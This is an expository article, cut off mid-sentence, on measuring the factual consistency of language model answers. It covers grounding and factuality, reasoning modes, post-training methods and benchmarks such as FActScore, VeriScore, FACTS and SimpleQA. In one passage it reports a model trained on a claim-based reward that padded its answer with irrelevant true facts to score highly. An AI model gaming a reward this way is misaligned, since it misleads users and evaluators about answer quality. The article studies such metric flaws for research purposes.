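# Measuring the factual consistency of language model answers when reasoning, training and selection vary

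## What factual consistency means and what is varied

Factual consistency is the agreement of a language model's answer with a reference, which may be a document that the user supplies, established facts about the world, or the same model's answers on other occasions. A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It can answer directly, write out its reasoning first, or produce several drafts from which a scoring program picks one. The facts it states can change with the method, and with further training after the model has learned to predict text. Studies of these effects often have conflicting results, partly because researchers measure different properties and call them all factual consistency.

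### Grounding, factuality and agreement

Grounding is consistency with a document in the prompt. Factuality is consistency with established facts about the world. Agreement is consistency among a model's answers, true or not, when the question is reworded, the model is run again or the method of answering changes.

An invented case separates them. A user pastes in a leaflet about Paris with a misprint that puts the opening of the Eiffel Tower in 1899. The tower opened in 1889, and construction began in 1887. The user asks for the year of the opening, then asks again in other words. Four models respond:

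| Model | First wording | Second wording | Grounding | Factuality | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1899 | 1899 | passes | fails | passes |
| B | 1889 | 1889 | fails | passes | passes |
| C | 1887 | 1887 | fails | fails | passes |
| D | 1889 | 1899 | fails, then passes | passes, then fails | fails |

Model C gets full marks for agreement because it repeats the same error. Model D would get full marks for factuality on any test that used only the first wording. A fifth answer would avoid the choice between A and B by saying that the leaflet gives the date as 1899 but the tower opened in 1889. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) accepts that kind of answer as faithful, because the correction is open and separate from the report of the source.

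Zahraei and colleagues measured how faithfully models report a source that conflicts with what they have learned. They built 940 pairs of documents that differ only in the central claim, which matches what models have learned in one version and conflicts with it in the other. They then asked models for summaries, which should only report the source. Every model reported the conflicting version less faithfully, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points when it answered directly. Some of the documents contain prejudiced or unsafe claims, so the gap reflects the effects of safety training as well as factual correction. A summary that silently corrects a false source is more factual but less grounded, and which of the two matters depends on the use. Zahraei and colleagues give the example of software that extracts clinical notes, which has to preserve the symptoms a patient reported even where they conflict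 with medical knowledge.

Models also differ in which property they are good at. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored 15 models on four benchmarks, including one for long answers based on documents and one for factual questions answered from memory. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% on the documents and 30.7% from memory, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% and 57.1%. Their averages over the four benchmarks were close, at 50.4 and 52.0, so the average doesn't show which property each model is better at.

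*Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed work from 2019 to 2025 and found no commonly agreed definition of consistency. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reserves "factual consistency" for agreement with the input and calls agreement with the world "factual correctness". *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "factual consistency" for logical coherence between answers, meaning that a model that accepts a statement should reject whatever contradicts it. "Faithfulness" usually means grounding, but in research on reasoning it often means that the written reasoning reflects how the model arrived at its answer, which is a separate topic.

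The term "hallucination" usually refers to a statement presented as fact that is false or that the given source does not support. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue for limiting the term to output that conflicts with the prompt or with the model's training data. Suppose a model's training data end in September 2023, and a user asks it in December 2024 for the latest Summer Olympics. The answer "Tokyo" is false, but it is not a hallucination on their definition. They argue that the distinction matters in practice because a model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, without any added knowledge, whereas an outdated model needs new information. Outsiders can rarely inspect training data, so Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a substitute, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it.

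### Where the three senses came from

Grounding came first, from research on automatic summarization, where neural summarizers wrote fluent sentences that their source texts did not support. *Faithful to the Original* (2017) tried to fix this by extracting descriptions of facts from the source sentence and feeding them to the summarizer along with the sentence. It reported 80% fewer fake summaries on a standard news dataset.

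Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, then measured the problem on a larger scale. Annotators compared 500 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries from four systems. Depending on the system, 73% to 79% of summaries contained material that the article did not support. For the best system, 26.9% of summaries were fully grounded, or 34.7% if ungrounded but true summaries are included. The journalists' own summaries contained unsupported material in 76.9% of cases. A BBC opening sentence often carries background that the rest of the article omits, so the high rates partly reflect the dataset. Li and colleagues put the usual figure for the best summarizers of the time at about 30%.

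Work on agreement started from the idea of using a language model as a database, which should return the same entry however the user words the query. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 328 fill-in-the-blank phrasings for 38 relations. One relation links a television series to its first network, and its phrasings include "premiered" and "originally aired". BERT-large, one of the better models, gave the same answer for 61.1% of pairs of phrasings and was right 48.1% of the time. A baseline that always gave the most common answer for a relation was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate. Later studies kept this design. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) revised the phrasings, and *Hallucination-R1* (2026) concentrates on questions that a model answers correctly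 as first worded but wrongly when paraphrased. Such failures suggest that the model has stored the fact but does not retrieve it reliably.

Researchers began to study open-ended factuality when chatbots started writing long answers with no source document and no single correct reply. *FActScore* (2023) splits an answer into short factual claims and counts the share that a knowledge source supports. It does not measure what an answer leaves out, so a model can raise its score by writing less.

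### Ways of producing an answer

A reasoning variant is a way of producing an answer from a model. The simplest variant is the direct answer, in which the model replies without reasoning first.

Chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes out before the answer. A user can prompt for it by showing the model a few worked examples or by adding a line such as "Let's think step by step" (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*).

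In thinking mode, the model writes a reasoning trace without being asked, because its developer trained it to do so. Users can often switch this mode off. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe this switch in the Qwen3 models they studied in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*. Both modes use the same weights, which are the numbers set during training. To turn thinking off, the software puts an empty reasoning block in the prompt, and the model goes straight to the answer. Experimenters can therefore compare the two modes without changing the model.

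Prompted reasoning and thinking mode are different interventions, even though both put text before the answer. *Same Formulas, Different Semantics* (2026), a study of logic questions, treated them as separate conditions. In a pilot, GPT-4.1 received an added request for a derivation of at most five sentences, which changes the wording of the prompt. A DeepSeek model received the original prompt with reasoning effort set to high, which changes only the amount of computation.

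Thinking mode also has a budget, which users set as an effort level or a maximum number of tokens. A tight limit can spoil a comparison, because the model may use up its tokens on hidden reasoning before it reaches its answer. For one rerun at high effort, the same study allowed 8,192 tokens, twice its usual limit for that model.

Other variants generate more than one text:

- In a vote, the model answers the same question several times and the system returns the most common answer. This suits short answers, since two long ones rarely match. Many papers call the method "self-consistency".
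- In reranking, a scoring program rates several answers and the system returns the highest-rated one. A reranker can only choose from what the model has produced, so its ceiling is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.
- In draft-then-check prompting, the model writes an answer, and further prompts ask it to verify and revise the draft. The checker is usually the same model, with the same gaps in what it has learned.

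In an early reranking test, Maynez and colleagues picked the best-supported of four summaries for each article, which raised the share of fully grounded summaries from 26.9% to 31.5%. Each of the four came from a different system, so the result provides little evidence about choosing among drafts from one model.

### Sampling and training

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score z. The software turns these scores into probabilities and draws a token, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly sampling favors high-scoring tokens, by making each token's probability proportional to exp(z/T). A token that scores one point higher than another is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn at temperature 1, 7.4 times at 0.5 and 1.6 times at 2. At temperature zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token.

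Temperature affects any measurement of agreement. Novikova and colleagues warn that a high setting can exaggerate inconsistency because it makes the model produce tokens that it would normally rarely produce. Results from a single run can also be misleading. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense reasoning, consistency across repeated runs was on average 10.3 percentage points below accuracy, which suggests that some answers were correct by chance.

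Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a large body of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) groups the training that follows into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model example requests with good answers and raises the probability of those answers. It mainly teaches the format of a helpful reply.

Preference training moves the model toward answers that people, or a model of their judgments, prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs directly, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Lambert describes this stage as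 largely about style. It favors true answers only to the extent that the people or models making the comparisons detect and reward truth.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program or an answer key checks each output and sets the reward. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the method under that name in *Tülu 3* and used it for tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. They also published a copy of their model after each of the three training stages, so other researchers can see at which stage a behavior appears.

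Many such projects use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers one question several times, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward r with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of +1 and a wrong one −1, and one of four answers is right. The right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to training.

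Factual questions fit this scheme less neatly than mathematics, because a correct answer can take many forms. Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained their Qwen3 models with GRPO, using a larger model to compare each response with the answer key. A match scored +1 and anything else −1, apart from a small bonus for correct formatting. Under that rule, abstention, meaning an admission that the model does not know, is penalized as much as a false answer.

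These methods usually grade answers one at a time. Pres and colleagues point out that such an objective doesn't compare the answers to two related questions, and they propose adding a term that does. Without such a term, agreement has to arise as a by-product of getting individual answers right.

### Automatic scoring

Human checking is slow, so most studies score answers with another model. An entailment model is a classifier that judges whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or is neutral to it. To score grounding, researchers give it the document and the answer. Maynez and colleagues found that entailment scores had a correlation of 0.43 with human judgments of grounding, compared with 0.20 for ROUGE-1, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference summary. A correlation of 0.43 is still moderate, and the score is easy to game because a summary that copies the document's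 first sentence always passes.

A judge model is a language model prompted to grade another model's output. The prompt has to state what the output is checked against, because a judge asked only whether an answer is "accurate" may check it against either the supplied knowledge or facts about the world. *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025) had GPT-4o give separate grades for faithfulness to the supplied knowledge and factuality about the world, with a definition of each.

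### Two questions for the evidence

Whether a finding that reasoning or training changes factual consistency holds up depends partly on whether the score measures what it is meant to measure. For example, variation between repeated answers is often used as a sign of hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 measures of model uncertainty, many based on such variation, and found that their link with hallucination was often weak and changed with the task and the model. The three models tested were small and dated from 2023, so the figures may not apply to current systems, but studies that treat variation as a sign of hallucination still need to test that assumption.

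A difference in factual consistency between two models could come from reasoning or from training. Released models usually differ in size, data and several stages of training, so a gap between a reasoning model and an ordinary one has many possible explanations. Comparing one model's answers with thinking on and off rules out most of them. Comparing a model before and after a training stage narrows the cause to that stage, but either the algorithm or the training data used in it could be responsible.

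## Scoring long answers claim by claim or against a document

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so a single right-or-wrong score discards most of the information. *FActScore* found that 40% of sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT combined supported and unsupported facts. Scoring methods differ in how finely they divide an answer and in what they compare the pieces with.

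The oldest automatic scores, BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR, measure word overlap with a human-written reference. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, note that "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" shares nearly all its words with "I am not writing my paper in Vancouver", which contradicts it. BERTScore compares numerical representations of words instead, so synonyms can match. Both kinds remain in use. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *Faithfulness metric fusion*, call word-overlap scores ubiquitous, largely because they need little computation, although many studies find that they agree poorly with human judgment.

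### Entailment models

Early attempts to check summaries with entailment models did little better than chance. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, traced the failure to length: the models had learned from pairs of single sentences, but researchers were giving them whole documents. SummaC splits the document and the summary into sentences and runs the entailment model on every pair. One of their examples has four document sentences and three summary sentences, with these probabilities of entailment:

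| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The score is 0.67, the average of the highest values. The low value in the last column shows that nothing in the document supports the third sentence. When the model received both texts whole, it gave a probability of 0.91 and missed the error. Because this method keeps only the maximum, one misjudged pair can give a false sentence a high score. A second version of SummaC therefore sorts all the scores for a summary sentence into 50 bins and learns from artificial examples how much weight to give each bin.

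AlignScore uses larger pieces of the source, which can support a claim that no single sentence in them supports. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes how the method splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, compares every sentence of the answer with every chunk, keeps the highest score for each sentence and averages these scores. AlignScore's classifier was trained on data for seven tasks, including paraphrase, question answering and fact verification.

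*MiniCheck* (2024) trains a small model to check claims whose support is spread over several sentences. GPT-3.5 first splits a human-written claim into atomic facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination, and then a document containing all of these sentences. Leaving one sentence out gives a similar document that no longer supports the claim. A second procedure starts from real documents and deletes sentences from them. The two procedures produced 14,000 training examples, and 21,000 more came from an existing entailment dataset. The resulting 770-million-parameter model matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost.

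A summary of an interview about airlines contains the kind of error it targets. The summary states that experts reject the airlines' claim that weather and labor problems are beyond their control. In the interview, the expert accepts the point about weather and rejects only the one about labor. To find the mistake, a checker has to test both halves of the sentence and combine two remarks.

These scorers measure grounding, so a low score is not evidence that a statement is false.

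### Questions and answers

QAGS, the method that Wang, Cho and Lewis introduced, compares what a reader could learn from the summary with what the source contains:

1. A program picks out names and noun phrases in the summary, and a language model writes questions that have them as answers.
2. Filters remove duplicates, very short questions and questions that the answering model cannot answer. The 20 most probable questions remain.
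3. The answering model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source, by copying out a short span of text.
4. The program measures the word overlap between the two answers and averages it over all the questions.

In one example, a summary of a rugby report names Kevin Sinfield as the player who scored his first try of the season. The answer to "Who scored their first try of the season?" is "Kevin Sinfield" in the summary but "Joel Moon" in the article. A second question has no answer in the article, and the answer to a third is "six matches" in both texts. The score for these three questions is one third, and the mismatched answers show where the errors are.

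QAGS cannot detect omissions because its questions come from the summary. Laban and colleagues describe a later method, QuestEval, that also generates questions from the document and so penalizes missing content. Copied answers cause a different problem, because two correct answers can share few words.

### Atomic claims checked against evidence

Entailment models and QAGS need a source document, which an open question such as "Tell me about Marie Curie" does not supply. FActScore instead looks up each of the answer's short factual claims, called atomic claims, in a knowledge source. It then calculates

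factual precision = F / T

where T is the number of claims and F is the number that the source supports. The model's score is the average over all the prompts that it answers.

The formula assumes that whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, that every claim is equally important, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia meet these assumptions reasonably well. Human annotation gave ChatGPT a score of 58.3% and the older InstructGPT 42.5%. The score leaves out unanswered prompts, which affects the comparison because ChatGPT declined 14.2% of all prompts and InstructGPT 0.5%. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, so a model can raise its average by declining to write about obscure people. *OpenFActScore* (2025) provides an open-source version of the metric.

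SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) extended the approach to other subjects in 2024 by using Google Search as the evidence source. It extracts claims, rewrites them to replace vague references such as "his film", and drops those it classes as irrelevant. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that SAFE also extracted uncheckable statements, such as "I am 1000% better." SAFE split one description of a museum into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place." Such overlaps inflate both F and T, so claim counts from different extractors are not comparable.

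The VeriScore metric extracts only verifiable claims, meaning descriptions of a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. The extractor reads each sentence together with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace pronouns with names. VeriScore then searches Google using each claim as the query, and a language model compares the claim with up to ten results. A claim counts as supported only if the results support every part of it. All other claims count as unsupported, whether the results contradict them or are inconclusive.

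VeriScore remains a standard metric in 2026. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses it as its primary metric, with GPT-5 as the checker. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) uses it to evaluate models and uses a faster implementation to train them. The original implementation takes about two minutes per answer, and *VeriFastScore* (2025) also tries to speed it up.

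### Precision, recall and the choice of K

Precision alone favors short answers. SAFE and VeriScore therefore add a recall term based on K, the number of supported claims expected in a complete answer:

recall = min(F / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose one answer makes 20 claims, 16 of them supported, and another makes five claims, all supported. With K = 20, their recall is 0.8 and 0.25. The long answer has lower precision but twice the F1@K:

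| Answer | Supported claims | Precision | F1@5 | F1@20 | F1@40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 16 of 20 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Short | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

The short answer wins if K is 6 or less, and the long one wins if K is 7 or more.

F1@K can also reward guessing. When F is at most K, the formula simplifies to 2F / (T + K), and adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. With K = 20, the short answer scores 0.40, so a sixth claim would raise its expected score even if it had only a 25% chance of being supported.

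The main objection to the metric is that K does not depend on the question. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims the tested models produced in each domain, which was 32 for LongFact, 26 for biographies and 11 for a collection of user conversations. Adding a few wordy models to the comparison could therefore lower every other model's score. *Only Say What You Know* sets K to the median number of supported claims instead. *FactAlign* (2024) uses K = 100 and asks models for as many details as possible. The choice of K has a large effect on scores. Bang and colleagues cite LongFact results in which GPT-4 Turbo scores 95.0 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178.

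Song and colleagues acknowledge that the metric favors longer outputs. In their test, one version of GPT-3.5 averaged 16 sentences per answer and scored 56.0, while a later version averaged 8.6 sentences and scored 43.5. They attribute the lower score to the shorter answers. Chen and colleagues call K "a semi-arbitrary constant" and report the detail level, F, next to precision instead of combining the two, which leaves readers to decide how much extra detail is worth a given loss of precision.

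Another solution is to list the facts that a good answer should contain. *VeriFact* (2025) does this in a benchmark called FactRBench, which had to exclude questions such as the ten best restaurants in Tokyo because they have too many acceptable answers. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, also weight the facts by importance. Their system retrieves documents about the question, extracts facts and merges duplicates. A judge model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question (r) and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic (s). The weight of a fact is

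importance = α(r − 1)/4 + β(s − 1)/4

where α and β set the balance between the two ratings. Recall is the total weight of the facts that the answer covers, divided by the total weight of all the listed facts. With α and β both equal to 1, facts rated 5, 4 and 2 on both scales have weights of 2, 1.5 and 0.5. An answer that covers only the first has an unweighted recall of 0.33 and a weighted recall of 0.50.

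Jafari and colleagues tested six models and found that they covered the few most important facts better than the full list. They conclude that current models are much better at precision than at recall. Their figures support this for biographies and for LongForm, a set of prompts derived from web documents, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision. The method replaces an arbitrary K with a list that depends on what the search retrieves and how a judge model rates it. Jafari and colleagues note that missing or noisy documents distort the list.

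### Judge models with a rubric

A judge model can read the whole answer and the whole source together, without first extracting claims. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), from Google, applies this to long answers about documents of up to 32,000 tokens. Each prompt contains a document, a request and an instruction to answer only from the document. Judge models check whether the answer fulfills the request and whether the document supports every claim in the answer that needs support. An answer must pass both checks, and the final score averages the verdicts of several judges.

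The first check exists because vague answers are easy to support from the document. In one example from Cheng and colleagues, a user asks for the advantages and disadvantages of wind energy described in a report. The answer is that wind energy is clean and renewable but has some challenges. The report fully supports this answer, but the judges should reject it because it gives no specifics.

In FACTS Grounding, a single unsupported claim fails the entire answer, so the test is stricter for long answers. If each claim had an independent 98% chance of being grounded, an answer with 20 claims would pass 67% of the time and one with 40 claims 45% of the time, though both would have an expected factual precision of 98%. Scores from FACTS Grounding and VeriScore are therefore on different scales.

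Results also depend on the judges. The first version used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash led early on with 83.6%. The second version kept the prompts but used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges and gave them revised instructions. Its highest score in December 2025 was 74.2%, for the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro, but because the judging changed, the lower figure does not show that models became worse at grounding.

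### Prompt sets for long answers

In the Biography set, from *FActScore*, models write biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages, chosen to cover different nationalities, professions and degrees of fame. LongFact is broader, with 2,280 prompts that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics. Researchers often use only part of it. Chen and colleagues ran 250 prompts about specific objects, and Jafari and colleagues sampled 200 across the topics.

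Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FactBench*, used questions from real users instead. They started from a public collection of a million chatbot conversations, grouped the opening prompts by topic, and kept those that were clear, widely useful and checkable by web search. They then scored the answers that models had given and selected the 1,000 prompts with the worst results. Of these, 532 form a hard tier, based on answers from the strongest models in the collection, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. The other tiers hold 332 moderate and 136 easy prompts. Their score for an answer is

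(unsupported claims + 0.5 × undecidable claims) / √(all verifiable claims)

An undecidable claim is one that the search results neither confirm nor refute. Dividing by the square root of the number of claims, instead of the number itself, limits how much a long answer's supported claims can offset its errors. For example, an answer with 4 unsupported claims out of 16 and one with 8 out of 64 both score 1, although the second has half the error rate. Bayat and colleagues chose prompts on which particular models had done badly, so those models' error rates on FactBench are higher than in ordinary use.

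FACTORY (2025) contains difficult, human-verified prompts. Chen and colleagues report that leading models reach a factual precision of only about 40% on it. In their own tests with VeriScore, DeepSeek-V3 had a precision of 75.0% on LongFact and 22.3% on FACTORY's hard subset, so an average over several datasets depends heavily on which ones it includes. Their six datasets also include 141 prompts from FAVA, a hallucination benchmark, and 241 fact-seeking instructions from AlpacaFarm, a collection of user requests.

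The older sets are still in use. *ElementCheck* (2026) evaluates on a collection of 400 long answers that draws on Biography, LongFact and three other sources. Bayat and colleagues warn that fixed public prompts can leak into training data, and they designed FactBench so that researchers can add new prompts.

### The FACTS suite

In December 2025, Google combined FACTS Grounding with three other benchmarks. Each benchmark has public and private questions, and the private ones make it harder for developers to train on the test.

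| Part | Questions | Task | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 1,719 | Long answers based on a document | People wrote requests about documents in fields such as law, medicine and finance |
| Multimodal | 1,522 | Questions about an image | People listed the essential and optional facts for each answer |
| Parametric | 2,104 | Short factual answers from memory | Questions of interest to users that five open-weight models all got wrong |
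| Search | 1,884 | Short answers found with a search tool | People wrote 328 questions; Google generated the rest from Wikipedia and its Knowledge Graph |

The multimodal part has the most explicit rubric. To count as accurate, an answer has to cover the essential facts and contradict nothing in the rubric, the image or common knowledge. In one example, a user shows a photograph of a locomotive and asks what it is and when it was introduced. The two essential facts are the engine's identity (its railway and number) and the year 1949. An answer that identifies the engine but gives a different year covers the first fact and contradicts the second. GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro (64.7% against 58.8%) but passed the coverage check less often (59.9% against 67.7%).

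For the two short-answer parts, a judge model compares each reply with a reference answer. All models use the same search engine in the search part. The overall FACTS score is the average accuracy over the four parts, and these were the results for six of the 15 models in December 2025:

| Model | Overall | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
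| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Grok 4 | 53.6 | 54.7 | 25.7 | 58.6 | 75.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 51.3 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.9 | 58.3 | 41.5 | 16.0 | 67.9 |

Gemini 3 Pro led overall but was about five points behind its predecessor on grounding. The overall score counts an abstention as a failure, which lowers the scores of cautious models. GPT-5 mini, for example, declined to answer 67.6% of the parametric questions, and about half of the answers it gave were correct.

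Google built the benchmark, and its models took the top two places. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the preliminary answers for the parametric part and is its only judge. Cheng and colleagues report that a mixed panel of judges gave the same rankings, and human annotators verified the reference answers. Some of the filtering worked against Google's models, since the search part excludes every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching.

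### What the scores miss

Claim-based scores give full credit for true statements that have nothing to do with the question. Chen and colleagues saw this when they used such a score as a training reward. Asked who Leon Wildes is, their model replied that he is an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law, and the answer scored high on both precision and detail level. True padding can also raise F1@K. Recall stops rising once an answer has K supported claims, but each further true claim still raises precision if the answer contains any unsupported ones. The human annotators for *FActScore* did mark irrelevant claims, and the published percentages imply that these counted against the model. Excluding them would have raised ChatGPT's score from 58% to about 65%. Entailment models and QAGS also pass irrelevant sentences copied from the document. FACTS Grounding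 first rejects answers that fail to address the request, but an answer can address it and still contain padding.

Splitting an answer into claims also removes the connections between them. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence stating that a championship victory "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. Evidence for the victory and for the reputation does not show that one led to the other. An answer can also mislead without stating any connection. Suppose a biography states that a surgeon joined a hospital in 2010 and that deaths there doubled in 2011. Both statements may be true, but together they suggest that the surgeon caused the deaths, even if those deaths were in another department. SummaC and MiniCheck score each sentence separately, and QAGS generates questions about names and noun phrases, so none of them would flag the implication. A judge model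 given the whole answer could detect it, but only if its instructions cover misleading implications as well as unsupported claims.

The evidence source limits every factuality score. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims with Google results, which supported 55%, contradicted 2.8% and left the rest unresolved. VeriScore counts the unresolved claims as unsupported, so 1 − precision is not the share of false claims. *FActScore* examined 30 claims that annotators had marked as unsupported by Wikipedia. Seven had been judged errors mainly because Wikipedia did not mention them, and three were annotation mistakes, typically because the fact was missing from the person's own page. The effect can be much larger with automatic retrieval. Jafari and colleagues measured a precision of 13.3% for GPT-4o mini on the same 183 biographies where annotators had scored the older ChatGPT at 58.3%.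 Limited evidence and strict matching probably explain more of that gap than a decline in factuality.

Missing evidence can also distort comparisons between models, because some models' answers are harder to check. Bayat and colleagues found that the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had factual precision equal to or lower than that of the 70-billion version. They attribute this to the larger model producing more subjective statements, which their checker more often labeled undecidable.

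## Scoring short answers as right, wrong or unanswered

When a short question has one accepted answer, researchers can score a reply without splitting it into claims and searching for evidence on each. In closed-book question answering, a model answers such questions from memory, without documents or search tools, and a program compares each reply with a reference answer. The parametric part of the FACTS suite works this way. Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that can be answered from Wikipedia, since models have probably trained on it.

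### From two grades to three

TriviaQA (Joshi and colleagues, 2017) contains about 95,000 questions written by trivia enthusiasts. Software marks a reply right if it matches one of the accepted names for the answer, and wrong otherwise. For TruthfulQA (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote 817 questions on which many people hold false beliefs, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. They counted "I have no comment" as truthful, so a model could get a perfect score for truthfulness by never answering. They therefore also reported how many replies were both truthful and informative. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) describes both datasets as saturated, meaning that current models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them.

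OpenAI released a harder dataset, SimpleQA, in 2024. A judge model gives each answer one of three grades, as Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. One question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina in the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst.

| Grade | Rule | Example reply |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Contains the full reference answer and does not contradict it | "Wout Weghorst" |
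| Incorrect | Contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge | "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" |
| Not attempted | Lacks the full reference answer but does not contradict it | "I don't know the answer to that question" |

Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the judge on two. *Cortex* (2026) uses the same three grades but has its judge mark incomplete answers as incorrect, whereas the original rule counts them as not attempted if they contradict nothing. The same replies can therefore produce different error rates under the two rules.

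### Building SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

Human annotators had to write each SimpleQA question so that it had a single answer that would not change, for example by asking "which city" instead of "where". Each writer saw replies from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one reply was wrong. Another annotator then answered the question independently. Wei and colleagues kept it if the two answers matched and the supporting sources came from at least two websites, which left 4,326 questions. A third annotator then answered 1,000 of these and agreed with the reference answer 94.4% of the time. After examining the mismatches, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty. One asked for the year in which an exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but the car had appeared there in two years.

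Haas and colleagues, at Google, found further problems. The dataset included 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and nearly a third of all answers were dates. They reduced it to 1,000 questions in six steps:

1. They kept one question per source document, leaving 3,095.
2. They removed near-duplicates, leaving 2,664.
3. They removed questions whose source websites restrict the use of their content by AI developers, leaving 1,855.
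4. They balanced the topics and types of answer, leaving 1,218.
5. They corrected or removed questions on which sources conflicted, leaving 1,073.
6. They dropped the easiest questions, leaving 1,000.

They also changed how the judge grades numbers. When asked for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, one model answered 2,111,532. The original judge rejected this because the reference was 2,111,578. The new reference accepts any number from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. Adding such ranges raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 1.9 points on the same questions. Under another new instruction, the judge marks a reply as not attempted if it lists several candidates without choosing one, so a model gains nothing by listing guesses.

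Haas and colleagues preferred questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly when they had to choose between questions. This may partly explain why GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on their version than on the original dataset, and two newer Claude models about four points lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro led on both versions, so its first place does not depend on the filtering. With search tools, models get nearly every question right, so the dataset is useful only as a test of memory.

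### AA-Omniscience

SimpleQA covers subjects such as television, sport and art. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, wanted questions closer to professional work. The original dataset in their paper, *AA-Omniscience*, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities.

A language model agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded those that were ambiguous or depended too much on one document. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to specify a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about the date the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified.

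Before each question, Jackson and colleagues tell the model to answer only if it is confident, and that abstention is better than a wrong answer. Their judge has a fourth grade, "partially correct", for answers at the wrong level of detail. If the reference is 24.8, an answer of 25 is partially correct. The main score is

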